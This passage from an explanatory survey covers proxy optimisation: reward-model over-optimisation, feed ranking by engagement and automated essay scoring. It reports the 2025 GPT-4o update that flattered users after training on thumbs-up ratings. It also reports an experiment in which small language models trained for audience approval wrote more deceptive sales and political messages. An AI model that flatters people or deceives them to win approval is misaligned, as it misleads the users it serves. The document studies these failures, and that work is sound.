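Newer work asks how much more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly like

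√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning returns to picking the best of many draws. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. A budget K much smaller than log M wastes information, while a larger one invites over-optimisation.

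They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve based on log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, and only the larger proxies gave a clear reason to prefer the square root. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 makes √log M only 1.4 times as large.

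The gold judge was again a model. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the reward. They leave full training and tests with human preferences to future work. Their theory also only covers normally distributed gold rewards. They compare it with a similar theoretical model in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, in which an agent that optimises over a very large set of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

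Kwa and colleagues show that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty cannot guarantee good behaviour. For example, a language model could behave normally except for one answer in 100,000 that scores a million, which would raise its average reward by about 10. The KL divergence can be smaller still if such answers are rarer and score higher. But if quality and error are independent and both thin-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises expected quality without bound.

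Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts to check whether the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were thin-tailed. They mostly appeared to be, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary training. But a thin-tailed reward only suggests thin-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues think the assumption of independence is probably false in practice. Their proof shows only that badly behaved policies exist, and training might never produce them.

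### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post OpenAI published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

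The ratings were a reasonable proxy because, as OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But people may approve of an answer because it helped them or because it pleased them, and they often cannot tell at the time whether advice is good. Training on approval rewards both kinds of answer, and because agreeing with someone is easier than being right, a model can learn to please people instead of helping them.

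OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release. Results looked good in its standard tests and in a trial of the new model with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether people like a model has much the same error as a reward for being liked, so it can miss that error, just as test cases with a faulty label cannot expose the fault.

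The episode is good evidence that this can happen in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence about the role of the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not report how much each contributed.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for approval and then checked whether the models had become less honest. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates, and social-media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people, who read two messages about each product, candidate or story, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of them chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the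 model also learned to predict the comments.

Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages for deception. The messages were about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table gives results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than its original version.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
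|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The relative increases were large, up to 188.6% for Qwen on social media, but the starting levels were low. Out of 1,024 outputs, Llama wrote about three more misleading sales pitches after training, and Qwen wrote about 32 more misleading social media posts.

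The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points and deception by 14.0% with text feedback, compared with 6.3 points and 5.7% with the simpler method. Qwen became more deceptive in sales but won hardly any more often, and Llama became more accurate on social media while winning more often.

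El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. Averaged over both models and training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populist language in elections by 19.3%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 5.7%. The direction of the effect therefore depends partly on how the researchers describe the audience. They ran the deception check three times on each set of messages, which measures the check's consistency but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

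Human readers chose the trained Llama's product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the rate in simulation. This supports the claim that the training made the descriptions more persuasive. It does not show that people preferred the deceptive ones, and the comparisons did not involve actual purchases.

If the pattern holds in real markets, it creates a moral hazard, because the seller keeps the extra revenue while the buyer is left with a watch case that is not made of what the seller claimed. Real buyers can also return the case, leave a bad review or consult other sources, none of which the simulated audience could do. El and Zou acknowledge that training on feedback from real users might reduce deception for this reason. The size of the reduction depends on whether users discover the deception before they give their approval, and they usually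 click or give a thumbs-up before they find out.

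## Clicks and watch time as a measure of what people want

Social media and video sites depend on records of what users do, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares, which they call engagement. These records cost almost nothing to collect and cover nearly every user, so engagement is the obvious proxy for what people want to see.

### How a feed is ranked

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app picks for each user. When someone opens the app, a program gathers candidates from the accounts they follow and from elsewhere. For each candidate, a model predicts the probability that this user will take each of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

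score = w₁P(action 1) + w₂P(action 2) + ...

The highest-scoring posts go to the top, subject to further rules such as a limit on consecutive posts from one account. Engineers can check the probabilities against what users do, but they have no such check on the weights, which express somebody's opinion about how much each action is worth.

Twitter (now X) released much of its ranking code in 2023, including the weights it gave to users' predicted reactions. A like counted for 0.5, a retweet for 1 and a reply for 13.5. A negative reaction, such as asking to see fewer similar posts, counted for −74. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 1% chance of replying. The photo's score is 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.245. An insulting political post has a 4% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores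 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.58. The insult ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If there were also a 0.5% chance that the user would ask for fewer posts like the insult, its score would fall by 0.37 to 0.21, and the photo would rank first. The order can therefore depend on very rare actions, and a user who dislikes a post but never gives negative feedback doesn't lower its score through this part of the formula.

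YouTube's switch from views to watch time in 2012 required a different calculation, which *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes. The company's engineers trained a model to distinguish videos that users watched from videos they were shown but ignored, and weighted each watched video by the time spent on it. Suppose the site offers a lecture 100 times, and two people watch it for ten minutes each. The model learns odds of 20/98, or about 0.20, which is close to the average number of minutes watched per offer. If the site also offers a video with a misleading thumbnail 100 times, and ten people click on it but give up after half a minute, its odds are only 5/90, or about 0.06. A ranking by clicks would have put the misleading video far ahead, with ten clicks to the lecture's two.

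*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes a later YouTube system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers set the balance between them by hand. The system also corrects for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of a list. Otherwise, clicks caused by its own earlier rankings would be counted as evidence of users' tastes. The correction can't recover how a user would have responded to a video the site never showed them, which is the problem of selective labels again.

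### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and relatives, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. He cited research suggesting that contact with other people on social media was good for well-being, but that passively reading articles or watching videos might not be.

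In 2021 the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents about the change and reported on them in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. The documents showed that a like was worth one point, a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment 30. They also showed that a decline in comments and other interactions during 2017 had worried staff, so the company may have wanted more conversations as well as healthier ones.

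A comment takes more effort than a like, so it seemed like stronger evidence that a post mattered to someone, but people also put effort into arguments. According to the Journal, Facebook's own researchers warned that the new weights were encouraging outrage in politics and news.

Facebook's weighting of the angry-face emoji suggests that some of the damage was an honest mistake. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, 2021) reported that in 2017 Facebook started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and their overall activity did not change, so the old weight had apparently not increased engagement.

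Facebook had reduced the weight given to predicted chains of reshares for political and health posts, and staff proposed doing the same for other subjects. The Journal reported another internal note, from April 2020, saying that Zuckerberg would not go ahead if the change significantly reduced interaction. That resembles moral hazard, since Facebook would keep the interactions while the misinformation harmed other people. But the note is a second-hand account of one decision, and a manager who believed that comments showed real value to users could have decided the same way.

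### A user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that these sites would have a problem even if their operators cared only about users. They compare a site to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

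Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treat the reflective side's preferences as what the user actually wants. The impulsive side reacts only to the current item. If it likes the item, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive side is likely to do.

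Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective side wants more, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. After that point it gains nothing, but the session continues for as long as the impulsive side stays interested, which it does with probability p at each item. The paper calls p "moreishness". For a user who opens the app,

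expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

A higher p or a higher q lengthens the session, but only a higher q means the user has found more worth seeing. The time added by a higher p is time the user would rather have spent elsewhere.

Suppose a video is worth 1.5 to a user, the time it takes is worth 1, and the user would, on reflection, want to watch ten videos on average. The site then makes its videos harder to stop watching without making them any better.

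| Moreishness (p) | Expected items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user would be worse off opening the app and so stays away. Engagement is highest just before that point, at p = 5/6, when the average session has 15 items and the user gains nothing. An engineer watching session lengths would see steady progress until the user suddenly stopped opening the app.

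If the site instead improves its videos, so that the reflective side wants 13 items and p stays at zero, sessions also rise from ten items to 13. But the net value rises from 5 to 6.5 rather than falling to 2. The engineer can't tell from session length alone which change occurred.

More moreish videos can be better for the user, up to a point. If the value of an item rises with moreishness, say to 1.5 + 0.4p, the user's net value climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions are longest, at nearly 19 items. Raising engagement therefore helps the user at first and later makes them worse off, much like optimising the incomplete objectives of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that the effects of features such as autoplay depend on the videos they deliver.

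The model separates error from moral hazard. A company that wants to please its users but assumes that longer sessions mean happier users will choose the same videos as one that cares only about the money it earns from every item. An outsider who saw only the resulting feed could not tell the two apart. They would differ if both were offered a better measure of what users want, because only the first company would have a reason to use it.

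Some of the model's assumptions favour the site. It assumes that the user correctly predicts how each visit will go, so the net value never drops below zero. Someone who keeps expecting to watch just one video could keep opening the app and end up worse off. The model also assumes that past sessions have no effect on future appetite, so it does not describe habit or addiction. Its least certain assumption may be that the user's reflective side is always right. A person who says she should watch fewer comedies and more documentaries may be telling an interviewer what sounds respectable.

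### What producers learn to make

A ranking also affects what people post, because it determines who gets an audience. Facebook's political users reacted to the 2018 weights, just as YouTube creators changed the length of their videos to suit watch time. According to an internal report from 2019 described by the Wall Street Journal, one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones, and blamed the new algorithm. Politicians have a motive to blame somebody else for their attacks, but they were complaining about a change that they said had worked for them.

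Ordinary users also learn from the responses they get. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People who received more likes and retweets than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. Something else, such as the news, could have caused the change, but experiments on an artificial network showed similar learning. Much of this would happen even in an unranked feed, because followers would still reward outrage with likes. When a ranking favours replies, outrage that draws them is also rewarded with a larger audience.

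This sort of adaptation is very hard to test. A researcher can give a few thousand people a different feed, but politicians and newspapers will keep writing for the feed that everyone else sees.

### What users say about the posts they are shown

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of engagement with stated preferences in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had put at the top of the feed and the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated tweets from both sets without knowing which set each tweet came from.

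Of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% attacked a political out-group, compared with 38%. Readers said that the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred its choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets. On this evidence, engagement works tolerably well as a measure of what people want for most tweets, but fails for political ones.

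Milli and colleagues also tried reordering the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile tweets, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's views. A person who says he doesn't want to see any tweets from the other party is sincere, but a site that follows his preference may not be helping him understand an election.

### Experiments on political attitudes

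Whether angrier posts make people more hostile is a separate question. Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual algorithm for three months.

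The chronological feed made people use the sites much less. On Facebook, people with the usual feed spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group also saw about half as much uncivil content on Facebook, but over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on how much people disliked the other party, how extreme their opinions were or how much they knew about politics.

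*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. These experiments are well run and have large samples, and they count heavily against the idea that the ranking of a person's feed quickly changes what they think of the other side. But *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit untrustworthy news, so the feed used for comparison was not entirely typical.

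*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X, run without the company's help. The researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, without removing any. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, feelings towards the opposing party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer such posts, and about two points cooler among those who saw more.

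This is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility, but the effect is small, and ten days is too short to show whether it would grow or fade. A six-month trial around the same election changed the rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X together. It had a similar effect on feelings, narrowing the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by 1.5 points. Its broader index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. Participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X, so the less hostile rankings had very little effect on time spent on those two sites.

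The strongest result about political opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable.

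Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts and seeing their posts in a chronological feed. That could also explain some of the null results from 2020. Most participants in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years, and Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a summary for journalists, notes that those studies could not show whether earlier exposure had already shaped participants' views.

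The X experiment tested one company's algorithm at one time, so it does not show that engagement ranking in general favours conservatives. The conservative direction of the effect could have come from the company's other choices or from the accounts most active on X that year. The experiment also found no significant change in party loyalty or in hostility between the parties. Together with the other experiments, it supports the claim that a feed can shift some opinions. Much less evidence supports the popular claim that engagement ranking is a major cause of political hatred, although no experiment on individual users could detect a change in the whole political culture.

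### The radicalisation dispute

Critics have made the more serious accusation that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step towards extremism. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on the recommendations, wrote a program that started from a search, followed the top suggestions and repeated this many times. In *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018), the Guardian analysed the videos his program found most often before the 2016 American election. Of the 643 that favoured a candidate, 551 favoured Trump and 92 Hillary Clinton. YouTube replied that its recommendations reflected what people searched for and chose to watch. Chaslot's program had no viewing history and did not represent any particular viewer, so it showed where the suggestions could lead but not how many people followed them there.

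*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) tracked real users through their comments. The study collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels, along with more than 72 million comments, and sorted the channels into mainstream media and three increasingly extreme groups, ending with the white-nationalist "alt-right". Many of the people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on milder ones. This is good evidence that people move from milder channels to alt-right ones, but weaker evidence about why, because friends, other websites and the news can also change somebody's politics. When the researchers simulated a user without a viewing history, YouTube's video recommendations did not lead to the alt-right channels, although its channel recommendations sometimes did.

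Later studies used records of what people watched and how they got there. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) analysed the browsing histories of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos had a small but devoted audience, and viewers often reached them from other websites or from searches. The study found no sign that recommendations were systematically driving people to them. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,181 people about their attitudes, then tracked their viewing in 2020. About 6% watched a video from an extremist channel. These viewers tended to have already expressed strong racial or gender resentment, and they often subscribed to the channels they watched. YouTube seldom recommended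 these channels to anyone else.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the recommendations directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. From a certain point on, some bots copied what the user went on to watch, while others followed the recommendations. The videos watched by the bots that followed recommendations were less partisan on average than those watched by the bots that copied users, especially if the user had been a heavy consumer of partisan videos. These users were therefore choosing more partisan videos than the algorithm would have given them.

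The later studies are better designed for this question, and they make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations have turned large numbers of moderate viewers into extremists. They don't completely rule this out for the older system, because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content, and data from 2020 cannot show what Chaslot's viewers would have experienced. Subscriptions also may not be entirely the user's own choice. The experiment on X found that an algorithm can lead people to follow new accounts, and if YouTube once did the same, some subscriptions that now look like free choices began as recommendations. And on a site with billions of users, a path that only one viewer in 10,000 takes would still affect hundreds of thousands of people.

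### Time that people regret

Evidence on compulsive use comes mainly from experiments in which people gave up or limited social media. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people appeared no less happy, and sometimes happier, when researchers induced them to stay away. In one of the best-known experiments, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Deactivating it freed about an hour a day. People reported slightly better well-being, and many used Facebook less after the payments stopped. They also knew less about the news while off Facebook, so their time on it had some value.

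*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tried to separate wanted from unwanted use in an experiment with about 2,000 owners of Android phones. Some of them received an app that let them limit their own future use, and they cut their screen time substantially without being paid to. Others were paid to use social media less, and continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that part of their use was habit. The paper fitted an economic model to these responses and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on the model, but people who choose to limit their own use clearly don't value all the time they spend.

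Neither experiment varied the ranking. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram did, but their questions were mostly about politics. It is well established that algorithmic ranking makes people spend longer on these sites, and fairly well established that they would rather use them less overall. But it is not known how much of the extra time due to ranking is unwanted, and the amount probably differs between a teenager scrolling at two in the morning and a cook looking for recipes.

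### Courts and regulators

Lawyers have had to argue over cause and blame without a settled answer. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found, though not unanimously, that Meta and YouTube were negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said that using them from early childhood had led to addiction, depression and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible.

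Zuckerberg denied in court that Meta had tried to increase screen time. "If you make your product better, then people will use it more," he said, as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen's addiction to social media*. In the two-preference model, his claim holds if users have only a reflective side. But greater use does not show that a product is better, since people may also use it more because it has become harder to put down.

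American law shields websites from responsibility for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers attacked the endless feed, autoplay and notifications instead. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that jurors were told to disregard what she had watched. Separating design from content makes legal sense, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the harm from autoplay depends on what it plays. Meta blamed Kaley's problems on a turbulent home life. YouTube said she had watched its short vertical videos for an average of one minute a day. She had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so the verdict is weak evidence of how much engagement ranking harms young people in general.

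The case was a test for more than 1,600 similar ones. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state child exploitation laws, though that case has less bearing on how a feed is ranked. California has banned social media companies from giving users under 16 access to potentially addictive features. Google, Meta and TikTok sued the state over that law in November, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

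The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke it. On 10 July it made the same preliminary finding about Meta's Instagram and Facebook. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The legal blog Verfassungsblog called the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable in *Press-Release Governance* (2026).

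On 6 November the European Commission issued another preliminary finding, against TikTok's main feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it objects that users who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more and more of them. Users can press a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. In the two-preference model, the button records the reflective preference and viewing time records a mixture of both. If a teenager presses the button and then stares at the next video about dieting, the algorithm gives more weight to her viewing, which she may have been trying to overrule by pressing the button.

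TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and neither TikTok nor Meta has received a final decision yet. If the Commission confirms its views, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users explicitly ask for. This would remove a proxy that is often wrong about vulnerable users, but it is also the only signal many people give, since most viewers never press a button. TikTok would then have to rely on likes and comments, which also caused problems at Facebook.

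## Automated essay scoring: agreement with graders in place of good writing

An essay-scoring program learns from the scores of trained readers, who follow a written guide and try to judge the writing itself. These scores are much better training data than the clicks and viewing time that a social media feed learns from, because people often click and watch on impulse. But a program can match the readers' scores closely without measuring what the readers were looking for.

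### How the older engines work

Ellis Page developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s. He distinguished the quality he cared about, such as apt word choice, from a feature a computer could count that tends to accompany it, such as the share of words not on a list of common words. Perelman (2020) argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the field has not really moved beyond this idea.

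Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, has its own engine, called e-rater. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features it measures. They include errors in grammar and usage, variety of sentences, correct use of prepositions, length of words and rarity of vocabulary. The engine combines them in a weighted sum:

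score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

ETS chooses the weights that bring the total closest to human scores on a large set of past essays.

The number of words in the essay is not on the list, but it enters through two other features. "Organisation" counts the essay's discourse elements, such as an introduction or a supporting point, and "development" is their average length. Multiplied together, they give the length of the whole essay. If a formula uses the logarithm of each, with the same weight w, then

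w log(number of elements) + w log(average length) = w log(total length).

Two essays that differ only in length will therefore get different scores. Length helps predict a human grader's score because people who write well also tend to write more in a timed test.

### What weighted kappa measures

Developers usually report how well an engine agrees with human graders as a quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce, and counts a two-point difference as four times as bad as a one-point difference. Suppose a grader and a machine both score 100 essays from 1 to 3:

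| | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader gives 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Grader gives 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Grader gives 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

They differ by one point on 20 essays, so the total squared disagreement is 20. If somebody shuffled the machine's scores at random, an average of 50 essays would differ by one point and 12.5 by two, for a total of 50 + 4 × 12.5 = 100. Kappa is

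κ = 1 − 20/100 = 0.80,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The table doesn't show how the machine arrived at its scores. It could just be counting words, giving 1 to short essays, 2 to medium ones and 3 to long ones. Suppose students find this out and all pad their essays until they count as long, without changing their quality. The graders give the same scores as before, but the machine gives everyone a 3. The squared disagreement rises to 25 × 4 + 50 × 1 = 150, the same as expected by chance, so kappa drops from 0.80 to zero.

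Testing specialists would say that the word counter never had construct validity, which is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. High agreement with graders is some evidence of validity, but only for essays like those in the sample, by people who write the way those students did.

Developers sometimes point out that a machine's scores agree with a human grader's better than a second human's do. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *E-rater Performance on GRE Essay Variants*, found this for 10,648 essays in which people argued a position on an issue. The correlation was 0.77 between two human scores and 0.82 between a human score and e-rater's. E-rater can have the higher correlation without being the better judge, because its scores are more consistent. Every human score contains some random error, from tiredness for example, and two graders' errors are mostly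 unrelated. A machine that always gave the average grader's score would have no such error, and its correlation with a single grader would be √0.77, or about 0.88. E-rater's 0.82 is lower, so its scores only approximate the average grader's.

Barkaoui and Woodworth note that engines may also use different criteria from the human raters they imitate, or give the same criteria different weights. A PhD candidate in education, whom Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students*, objected more radically that an essay-scoring tool "assumes that there is a universal good way to write". The candidate also asked why schools set essays so mechanical that a computer can easily grade them like a human. Both of the candidate's complaints apply to any mass essay test with a fixed scoring guide, even if people grade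 it.

### Which groups e-rater scored differently

If the engine's errors were the same for every kind of writer, they would matter less. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated why they were not. An earlier summary of the research, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, gives figures for GRE essays from 2009 and 2010. These are some of the averages for the issue essay, on a scale of 1 to 6:

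| Group | Human graders | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 |
| Tested in India | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Asian | 3.50 | 3.59 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 |

Most of the differences were tiny, but e-rater scored test-takers in mainland China almost half a point higher than human graders did. In the other GRE task, which asks for a critique of a short argument, e-rater again scored mainland Chinese essays too high. It scored African American and Taiwanese test-takers lower than human graders did, by enough to exceed ETS's limits.

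The Chinese issue essays were longer than average and used rarer words, but they also contained more language errors. ETS asked five expert graders to rescore some of the essays whose e-rater and human scores differed most. Ramineni and colleagues concluded from this review that e-rater penalised language errors too little, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content.

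According to Ramineni and Williamson, the graders also seemed to reach a score by applying conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A grader might, for instance, give an essay that ignores the question no more than a 2, however fluent it is. In a weighted sum, extra paragraphs and rare words can make up for ignoring the question.

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, suggest that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching students to memorise long passages of correct, generic prose. Graders mark such passages down for straying from the topic, but e-rater gave them high scores. The gap between e-rater's scores and the graders' was smaller for the argument task, where memorised text is harder to use, which fits the explanation. Perelman thinks that e-rater's failure to detect many mistakes with "a" and "the"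 may also have helped Mandarin speakers. That can't be the main cause, because test-takers in Taiwan mostly speak Mandarin too and got no similar advantage from e-rater. He also suggests that e-rater marks African Americans down because it is good at detecting non-standard verb forms. This is plausible, but he cites no direct test of it.

### The human score with a machine check

These errors had little effect on anybody's GRE result because of how ETS used the engine. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) describes the rule. A person scores the essay, and e-rater also scores it as a check. If the two scores are within half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores. The researchers expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays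 to need a second reader, so the rule would avoid more than half of the second readings. They found no worrying differences between groups in the final scores.

In another test, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased the engine. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, yet the final writing scores agreed better than before, probably because a biased check sends more essays to a second person.

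The rule does leave a small gap, because generous mistakes about padded essays are more likely to go uncorrected than harsh ones. Suppose a padded essay deserves a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4. If the grader also gives it a 4, there is no second reading, although a correct score of 3 would have triggered one.

### Nonsense essays and ETS's filter

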